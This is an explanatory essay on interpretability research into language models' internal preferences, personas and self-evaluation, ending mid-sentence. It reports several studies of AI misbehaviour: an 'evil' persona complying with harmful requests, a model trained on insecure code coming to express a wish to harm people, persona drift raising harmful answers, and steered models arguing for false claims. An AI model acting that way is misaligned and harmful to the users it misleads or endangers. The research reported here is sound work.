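A steady verdict on the two cover letters could come from a judgement about them or from a habit, such as favouring any letter with numbers in it. Researchers try to tell judgement from habit by looking for a ranking in the network's internal vectors. In one model they have found something that behaves like a ranking, but it shifts with the character the model is playing, so it could belong to the network, to the character or to a single conversation.

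### What an internal ranking has to do

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, distinguish evaluative representations from descriptive ones. A network may represent an ice cream as cold and also as good, but only "good" ranks it. They expect an evaluative representation to meet three requirements:

- It predicts the model's choices in new cases.
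- It changes when the model's preference changes, even if the options stay the same.
- Steering the model along it changes what the model chooses.

A probe can easily predict a model's choices by accident, without detecting its preferences. If an assistant prefers writing stories to filling in tables, a probe that detects stories will predict many of its choices. But the probe would give the same reading after a prompt had made the model dislike stories, so changing the preference reveals that the probe detects stories, not preferences. Steering is also necessary because a reading can track the model's preferences closely without influencing them, just as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature without changing it.

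### Predicting choices on new tasks

Gilg and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, on a pool of 6,000 tasks. These included real requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition maths, harmful requests and requests that set values against each other. They gave each model two tasks at a time, in random order, and the model chose which to complete. They used these choices to fit a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

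They then took the model's internal vector x near the end of the user's message and trained a linear probe to predict the utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The probe learns one weight for each number in x. Together the weights form w, which the researchers call the preference vector. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000, and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. To check that the probe was not just learning which topics had high utilities, the experimenters sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

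They also trained a probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text and had made none of the choices. This baseline predicted the utilities less accurately than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, and the gap was wider on new topics. The content of the tasks therefore explains only part of the probes' success.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

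The experimenters next added prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". On tasks about cheese, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95.

A prompt like that nearly determines the answer, so they also wrote prompts with conflicting preferences. In one, they told the model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority. The probe still tracked the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

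In a subtler test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character either love or dislike an activity. The probe identified the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The best-known result involves a persona, meaning the character whose words the model is producing. A prompt told the model that it was Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The experimenters took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and wrote a compliant response into the model's own turn. They read the probe at the end of that response and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one:

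| Harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but its scores still favoured the harmless versions. The wording of the prompt therefore does not easily explain Gemma's reversal.

However, this reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response that the experimenters had written. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank without changing sign. The evidence that the preference vector tracks changing preferences is stronger for cheese than for evil.

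### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations on the tokens of one task and subtracted it on the tokens of the other, for 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. At a strength of 6% of the typical size of Gemma's activations, the model chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector on its tokens and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random direction of equal strength had no effect. They settled on the 6% limit after looking at the results, but a swing this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

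Steering only one task produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down worked much better than pushing it up, perhaps because the model already valued most harmless tasks highly.

Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicted utilities better there than in Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at 5% of the typical vector size produced a swing of at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering never produced a swing above 0.17. Qwen routes each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer along one direction. Gemma meets all three requirements, while Qwen has met only the two that do not involve intervention.

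Even in Gemma, the model can usually make the same choice without the preference vector. When the experimenters deleted that direction from the activations at every token, 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. So although the vector can control a choice, many other directions presumably also carry the information.

To look for the choice itself, the experimenters also ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the vectors from the end of that message into the original run. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. When they copied one layer at a time, only a band in the middle of the network had much effect. The choice therefore seems to exist before the model writes anything, in about the same place as the verdict on the letters in the earlier four-layer example.

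Part of what the experimenters copied was just a position, such as "the second option". In a smaller set of cases, copying reversed 84% of choices, and it still reversed 31% after they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. In the cover letter example, a tester who found a stored "first" would need to know whether it referred to the invoicing letter or to whichever letter came first.

### A shared axis for good and true

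An evaluative position can cover what is true as well as how tasks rank. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models judge both along the same internal direction.

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At a layer just past the middle, the main direction accounted for 26% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

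Steering along this direction also pushed the model towards calling news headlines positive or negative, and it changed the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged whether one letter of the alphabet comes before another, its position on this axis correlated at 0.995 with its position on an axis derived from that factual task. Lu, Song and Wang therefore call it the Valence-Assent Axis, where assent means accepting a claim as true. Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also separated true statements from false ones.

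The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because true and false statements form two groups, and any two directions that separate the groups widely will give closely correlated readings, even if the directions differ a good deal. The axis may also represent agreement more than goodness or truth, since in smaller models it matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. "The second letter exaggerates" could be a true statement about a fault, so steering towards "good" might make an assistant either accept or reject it. Testing true but unwelcome statements would help show what the axis represents.

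The steering also affected the model's written reasoning. Lu, Song and Wang asked the model to reason before answering and steered it towards the wrong answer. It defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that i comes before h. Asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed the differences between them when steered towards "no" and cited their classification when steered towards "yes". In all eight models tested, stronger steering towards the wrong answer produced more arguments that were coherent but false.

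On debatable topics, where the model could defend either side, a judge model rated much of the reasoning as factually correct and consistent with the conclusion even at the strongest steering setting: 67% of cases when the steering favoured opposition and 37% when it favoured support. A good argument for the first cover letter is therefore weak evidence that the argument produced the verdict. The experiment does not show that models ordinarily decide first and argue afterwards, because the experimenters pushed the model towards a verdict.

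### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

Gilg and colleagues showed how easily a probe can learn topic instead of value. They removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities for held-out tasks from the same pool almost as well as the original probe, but their accuracy collapsed on topics missing from the training data. They had learned information about particular topics that correlated with the model's preferences. Without the test on new topics, the researchers might have concluded that they had found several preference vectors.

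Errors in testing can produce impressive numbers, as the history of another result shows. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The data were conversations with two possible final replies, one of which a person had preferred. The first version reported that a small network reading the model's internal states picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and that a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. The third version reports 64.7% and 61.5%.

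The small network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first. If s(A, B) is its score when A comes first, and a positive score means choosing the first reply, the score splits into two parts:

content = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

order = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2

Suppose the person preferred A, and the network gives 1.0 when A comes first and 1.5 when B comes first. The content part is −0.25, so the network slightly favours the wrong reply. But the order part is 1.25, so a test that always puts A first counts the answer as correct. When the preferred reply came second, the real network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%.

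The linear probe's 84.5% came from leakage between training and test data. Kirin had represented each pair by the difference between the two replies' vectors, once as A − B and once as B − A, and had then split these rows at random into training and test sets. A test row could be the exact negative of a training row, so a probe that had memorised the training row automatically classified the test row correctly. Another probe, which labelled one reply at a time, scored only 21.75%, far below chance. It had often been trained on the other reply from the same conversation, which had the opposite label, and it predicted that label for the test reply.

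A second version fixed these errors but introduced another. Its software cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. This made 615 of 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 had been identical from the start. The scoring counted all of them as mistakes, so the probe's measured accuracy of 56.5% was too low.

The corrected result is weak but real, since choosing the longer reply works only 52% of the time. It also concerns what a person preferred, and a model can represent that people like a reply without ranking it highly itself, just as a critic can predict that a film will be popular and still dislike it. Gilg and colleagues avoided this confusion by fitting their probe to the model's own choices.

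A probe can also pass every test at the start of a conversation and fail later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They included prompts telling the model to give the opposite of the correct answer, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give.

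They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, the probe rated "no" as more factual than "yes" for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). By the end, it rated "yes" as more factual. Its readings on basic science hardly changed. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that it was conscious and the other that it was not, the probe's readings shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

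This could mean that the model's assessment of the claim changed, or that the direction came to represent something else, such as what the current speaker would accept. The probe's reading would be the same in both cases. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief, partly because science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. They tested only a few conversations and did not show that these readings caused the model's answers.

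### The network as an author of characters

The idea that a language model plays roles is older than these experiments. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described a pretrained model as a simulator, which can produce many different characters but is not any one of them. Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar view in 2023, which they called role-play. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises these views as holding that the same network might produce a knowledgeable physician for one prompt and a Shakespearean villain for another. If characters are that short-lived, "the first letter is stronger" is only what a helpful adviser would say at that point in the conversation.

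Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept most of this view but give one character a special status. In pretraining, a network has to predict what people in its texts will do. If Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the network can better continue the story by modeling what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default. On this account, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes or prefers, as readers ask about David, even if the network as a whole has no beliefs or preferences.

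Their best evidence is that when researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Insecure code doesn't teach this directly, but a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. This broad change did not occur when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was merely following instructions.

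Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how much this account explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, often drawn as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose whichever persona achieves some goal, even though no persona has that goal.

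One of their experiments bears on whether the network has preferences apart from the character. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the model will calculate a dice probability or plan how to poison a city's water. The message ends just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the more welcome outcome across many variants of the message. The base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

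Training an Assistant therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Those who hold the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired the preferences, while those who favour the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have carried over into other characters. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against treating the trained model as a neutral predictor of what users write.

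Other behaviour makes it less plausible that the model contains a hidden agent with its own aims. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued with code, as though the line came from a programming file. Outside a conversation, it usually behaves much like its base model, with no sign of a consistent goal.

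### How firmly the model stays in character

If the position on the cover letters belongs to the Assistant, it can be stable only while the model keeps playing the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three open models. Each model played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each role under several prompts. Averaging the internal vectors from each role's answers gave a location for that role.

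The roles varied mainly along one direction, and that direction was similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The experimenters defined the Assistant Axis as the average vector for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles.

The axis partly exists before post-training. Two base models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants or other helpful people when steered along it. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant from characters the network could already play, and some associations, such as being an AI, came later.

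To see whether models stay near this end, the experimenters had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models drifted little when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from the Assistant in conversations about users' emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that the model mostly responds to the current message instead of drifting steadily, although the two are hard to separate because messages within one conversation resemble each other.

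Advice on cover letters is the kind of practical task that kept the models in character. If the applicant wrote that forty rejections had left them unable to sleep, the model might drift towards another character, perhaps a comforting friend who praises whichever letter the applicant prefers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did not test whether drift changes such verdicts, but they found that models far from the Assistant end were more likely to give harmful answers. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from that end.

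They could also hold a model in place. Let v be the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest value they allowed along it. At certain layers they replaced each vector h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the vector reaches only 3 along the axis, this adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant. If it already reaches 6, nothing changes. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a dangerous persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. An ordinary assistant has no such limit unless its developers add one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to their default character.

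### What different characters share

A network that plays many characters might use separate machinery for each one's preferences, or the same machinery with different results. Gilg and colleagues tested this by applying their probe, trained on Gemma's default Assistant, to six other personas, including a mathematician who dislikes vague tasks, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross.

If the probe could read only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should match another persona's choices only as far as the two personas agree. Kross and the Assistant mostly disagree, with a correlation of −0.15 between their utilities. But when the experimenters applied the probe to Gemma's activations while Gemma played Kross, the predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.24. For each of the other five personas, the probe's predictions also had a higher correlation with the persona's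 utilities than the Assistant's utilities did.

A correlation of 0.24 is too low to show on its own that the characters share a preference system. The steering result is much stronger evidence, because the direction found in the Assistant moved the other personas' choices from about 5% to about 95%. It could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it does not simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended answers, steering towards "good" made Kross sound more evil but did not make the Assistant sound evil.

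The preference vector is therefore something like the points column on a judging form. Different judges use the same column, and anyone who changes the numbers changes the result, but the preferences recorded there are the judges'.

The experimenters also looked for a preference common to all the personas and found no clear sign of one. If every persona were a mask over the Assistant, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. In 28 of 30 pairings, however, the probe's predictions resembled the preferences of the persona it was trained on more than the Assistant's. After the experimenters allowed for the preferences of both personas in a pairing, what remained of the predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed closely by those of the Assistant, Aura (a persona that believes it has experiences)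 and the strategist.

This is evidence against a hidden Assistant in Gemma, but not against every view a network might hold. A linear probe could miss a preference that the network represents in a more complicated way, and prompted personas may have more in common than trained ones. When the experimenters trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the probe for the default Assistant barely predicted the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10). But in a smaller Llama model, a probe for the default assistant did work for eleven characters created by training.

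### Network, character or conversation

Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these things, if any, should count as a mind. We can use much of their argument to work out which one the verdict on the letters belongs to without answering that larger question.

If the network has the position, its verdict should stay the same whichever character it plays. The results from Gemma suggest that it doesn't, since the same network produces opposite preferences on request. The network clearly supplies what any competent verdict needs, such as knowledge of what employers value, and in Gemma it supplies a shared way to mark an option as good. The best reason to attribute preferences to the network too is the coin-toss experiment, in which Claude favoured the Assistant's preferred outcome while writing someone else's words.

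If the position belongs to the character, the model should give the same verdict in separate conversations when it plays the Assistant, and may give a different one when it plays a cynical recruiter. This explanation best fits the evidence on general preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes similarly across languages and wordings, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found the default Assistant in a recognisable place inside three models. The preference for welcome coin tosses was also absent before post-training. Similarly, the effect of stored valence on choices was nearly absent in OLMo's base model and grew mainly during DPO.

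The argument that the position belongs to the conversation starts from the fact that no verdict on these two letters can exist until someone pastes them in. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so no lasting individual takes part in it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries forward internal states, such as the planned rhyme in the "rabbit" couplet.

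They support this with cases in which a service switches models partway through a conversation. The new model cannot use the old one's keys and values, so it must process the transcript with its own weights. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Similarly, the transcript could contain "the first letter is stronger" when the new model's own processing favours the second. The verdict would then have changed even though the text looked like one adviser's work.

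These possibilities are compatible. Most likely, the network provides the means of ranking, the Assistant provides fairly general standards, such as preferring evidence to enthusiasm, and each conversation applies them to particular letters. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both a character that spans all of a model's conversations and one confined to a single conversation.

The choice affects what counts as instability. If one Assistant spans all conversations, it contradicts itself when it prefers the first letter on Monday and the second on Tuesday. If each conversation has its own adviser, the two verdicts are more like a disagreement between colleagues with the same training, and only a reversal within one conversation is a change of mind. A user who wants dependable advice has reason to care about consistency both within and between conversations, because a verdict that the model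 defends against every objection on Monday is of limited use if the model would have defended the other letter just as firmly in a new conversation.

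## Testing whether the model evaluates its own output

Suppose the assistant writes that the second cover letter reports the cut in invoicing errors, when the first one does. To deal with this mistake through self-evaluation, the model has to form an assessment, the assessment has to concern what the model wrote and not just how hard the question was, and it has to change what the model writes next. A model could meet some of these requirements but not others. For instance, it might register the mistake without changing what it writes next.

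There is good evidence of all three links in some open models for short factual answers, less for long reasoning, and almost none for matters of taste.

### When the model works out how sure it is

When a user asks an assistant how sure it is, it may reply "90%". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested when the model computes this figure. It could do so only when asked, using the question and the answer. Or it could assess every answer automatically, store the result in the cache and retrieve it when asked. Only a stored assessment could help the model in ordinary use, when nobody asks how sure it is.

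They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and trivia questions, of which it got 77% right. They then put each question and answer into a new prompt, in this order:

1. The question and the answer, which the prompt introduced as the model's own earlier answer.
2. A line break.
3. Instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
4. The word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

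The model can attend only to earlier text, so the vector at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instructions that follow. If that vector contains a confidence rating, the network computed it before anyone asked for one. Any assessment is also easier to isolate at the line break than at the last word of the answer, where the vector mixes it with the answer's content. The prompt's opening words may hint that someone will check the answer, but they don't mention confidence.

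### Changing the stored confidence

To steer the model, the experimenters averaged the line-break vectors for 25 answers it had called almost certain and subtracted the average for 25 it had given no chance. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflects confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's rating of other answers, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Both effects were strongest at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers (30–35), as one would expect if the network forms the rating at the line break and then moves it to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or just before the answer, where the network chooses the answer's first word.

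Patching tests whether the line break holds enough information to produce a rating on its own. The experimenters took 200 high-confidence answers and replaced the input vectors for their tokens with averages from other answers, so that the network could no longer tell what the answer was. The ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at one position in one layer and measured

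recovery = (restored rating − damaged rating) / (original rating − damaged rating)

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it to about 0.27.

This doesn't mean that the line break accounts for a quarter of the effect, because the damage was still spreading through every other position and layer. But other pathways may also contribute. Replacing only the line-break vector with an average, while leaving the answer intact, disrupted the ratings only partly. The experimenters regard the stored rating as the main pathway, but not the only one.

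The line-break vector might still contain the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. One experiment tested this by swapping these vectors between unrelated questions of similar length. A vector from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. The effects were largest at layer 26. Swaps between answers of equal confidence had less effect, so inserting a vector from another question doesn't fully explain the shifts.

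Finally, they traced the route by preventing one position from attending to another, across 12 layers at a time. For this test, they used a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| What the experimenters blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers where this had most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
| Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | – |
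| Colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The colon apparently doesn't assess the answer afresh, since cutting it off from the question and answer made no more difference than the control did. The information runs from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon. However, the control accounts for about half of the 21%, so much of the rating must survive by other routes. In the longer prompt, with over a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking the direct path between them had no effect. Blocking every later token in that prompt from reading the last word of the answer changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% changed when the line break alone could still read it.

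Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, gave similar results, except that replacing Magistral's line-break vector with an average had no effect. Probes could also predict Magistral's confidence from its written reasoning, more accurately towards the end, so the line break was probably only one of several places that held the rating.

### More than the probability of the words

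The network already gives every token in an answer a probability, and stated confidence might be nothing more than a report of those probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues calculated six summaries of them, including the average, the lowest and the highest log-probability in the answer. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the line-break vector at layer 40 explained another 38%:

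R²(vector and token probabilities) − R²(token probabilities) = 0.38

So the stored rating contains a good deal of information that the token probabilities lack, although about half the variance remains unexplained. But given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the average token probability favoured the correct one 75% of the time, and stated confidence did so 71% of the time. (This measure is the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.) The model has an assessment of its own, but a user deciding which answers to trust would do slightly better with the token probabilities.

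### Catching an error and fixing it

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the same stored signal helps a model notice and fix its own mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, saw each answer again, said whether it was correct, and then gave a second answer. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause the second answer to differ from the first.

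Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. Out of every 100 wrong answers, it therefore changed about 49 and corrected about 15. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Token probabilities predicted which mistakes Gemma would flag no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence scored 0.74, and a probe on the line-break vector scored 0.96, even though that vector comes before the request to check the answer. The probe also predicted which changed answers would be right, weakly in Gemma (0.61) and better in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77). The network may therefore contain some information about whether it could do better that doesn't appear in its written output.

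The stored signal also influenced the checking. When the experimenters hid the answer by averaging its vectors, Gemma lost nearly all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line-break vector at layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing this vector alone did not reduce the ability, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

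The theory behind these experiments distinguishes first-order confidence, which comes from the process that chose the answer, from second-order confidence, which comes from a partly separate assessment made afterwards. A purely first-order system could still conclude from the probability alone that its answer was probably wrong, for example if the most probable option had a probability of only 30%. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a system could never conclude it was wrong, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option. Token probabilities don't predict which mistakes Gemma flags, which is better evidence of a separate assessment.

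Gemma's assessment depends on the particular answer and not only on the question, since the assessment is lost when the answer is hidden. But the experimenters had pasted the answers into a prompt, and they also tested wrong answers that Gemma had not written. Gemma detected those more easily than its own mistakes, especially when they were unrelated to the question. This is unsurprising, because a model's own mistakes were plausible enough for it to generate. The network seems to assess whatever answer it is given without needing to recognise the answer as its own, which is all that a self-evaluation loop requires.

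### Choosing whether to answer

A model's assessment of its own output might affect its behavior only when someone asks for that assessment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for an effect by giving models the option not to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four choices each and got 63.7% right. When asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

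The calibrated probability of GPT-4o's original answer predicted when it would abstain. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily one could look up the answer. The experimenters recorded the probability before they gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, so the option could not have influenced it. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the probability was about 77%.

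They next steered Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if steering made the model answer more often without adding to its knowledge.

The experimenters attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of confidence compares the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. Greedy decoding picks whichever is higher, so the measure already determines the decision. They also built the steering vector from this comparison, so the vector may partly encode reluctance to abstain.

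In a further test, the prompt told the models to abstain unless their confidence exceeded a threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but was far too cautious. Its behaviour roughly fitted

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

where C is the probability of its original answer in percent and T is the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. With 80% confidence, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at any threshold below 80%. Gemma hardly reacted to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Models can use their confidence to control what they do, but whether they use it depends on how someone asks.

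The experimenters steered the model before it had answered, so they changed its forecast of how well it would do, not its assessment of something it had written. The confidence that models stated after seeing their own answers is closer to such an assessment. It predicted abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after the experimenters controlled for the answer's probability, but they did not intervene on it in this experiment.

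### A signal for being on the right track

On longer tasks, a model needs to detect partway through that its approach is failing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal of this in Qwen3-8B. "Value" here means roughly what it does in reinforcement learning, the expected reward from the current point on.

They constructed 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and hears only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph written after this discovery and compared the words after the dash, when success is assured, with the words before it:

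v = average over conversations of (mean vector after the dash − mean vector before it)

They did the same for 49 other rules. The resulting direction, the value axis, also separated the words before and after success for 25 rules not used to build it, with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21–22. This separation could partly reflect position, since the words after success always come later in the paragraph. Other tasks provide better evidence because they don't have this ordering.

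In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each of 455 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. About 35% of the solutions contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", which Jiang and colleagues counted as backtracking. These solutions had lower readings on the value axis than others of similar length, and the reading fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Correct code also had higher readings than versions with bugs or shuffled lines, though the difference was smaller for subtle bugs.

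The model backtracked less often when steered towards high value and more often when steered towards low value. Steering also changed how often it said that an unfinished solution would succeed. When the experimenters asked instead whether the solution would fail, the effect reversed, so the steering did not simply promote the word "yes".

These results connect a running assessment to what the model writes next, but counting phrases can't show whether the model changed its approach. A model that has become hesitant may write "wait" more often without finding more mistakes. Low-value steering also made the model's code longer and filled it with rambling comments.

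Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The copies chose their trained word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The value axis changed much less, ranking that word highest in 36% of trials, up from 21%. In unrelated programming work, the copies also wrote fewer comments when they used their trained word to name things, as though they had become surer of their code.

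Two controls suggest that the value axis is not a scale of what the model thinks is good. After training, the reading for the favourite word rose when the word appeared in the model's reply (from 24% to 36% in ten copies), but hardly changed when it appeared in the user's list. In the original model, steering a word towards high value in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. A different axis, which contrasts a paragraph written after the first +1 with one written before it, did affect the choice.

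The value axis therefore tracks the model's estimate of how well its current course will go, not its evaluation of the options. "Is Taiwan China?" was among the prompts with the lowest readings, while requests to extract figures from a passage had some of the highest. The low reading for the Taiwan question suggests that the model predicts trouble in answering, not that it holds a particular view about Taiwan. Similarly, a high reading after "the first letter is stronger" might mean that the assistant predicts its reply will succeed, either because the letter is better or because the user seems to want that verdict. Steering towards high value would probably make the assistant defend its verdict more firmly in both cases.

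### When models review their own answers

Internal signals of doubt would be of little use if models could not correct themselves. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to review it without outside help. Some earlier reports of success had depended on using information about the right answer to decide when the model should try again.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that the result depends on the task. A review raises accuracy only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils:

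change in accuracy = wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong

| Model and task | First answer correct | After review | Made right | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

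The logic task is to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and none of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the other reasoning tasks, some models spoiled nearly as many answers as they fixed, or slightly more. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than before. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing an answer with answering the question again, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than from evaluation.

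An assistant advising on cover letters can reread them to check which one mentions invoicing errors, but rereading can't confirm which one an employer would prefer. If the assistant recommends a different letter after simply being asked to review its answer, it has changed its position without being given a new reason, so the position was not stable.

### Mistakes in the model's own turn

Models often have the knowledge to correct a mistake and still let it stand. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would correct it. When the model's own turn began with "The answer is 3", it often just stopped there. Tsui measured the gap as

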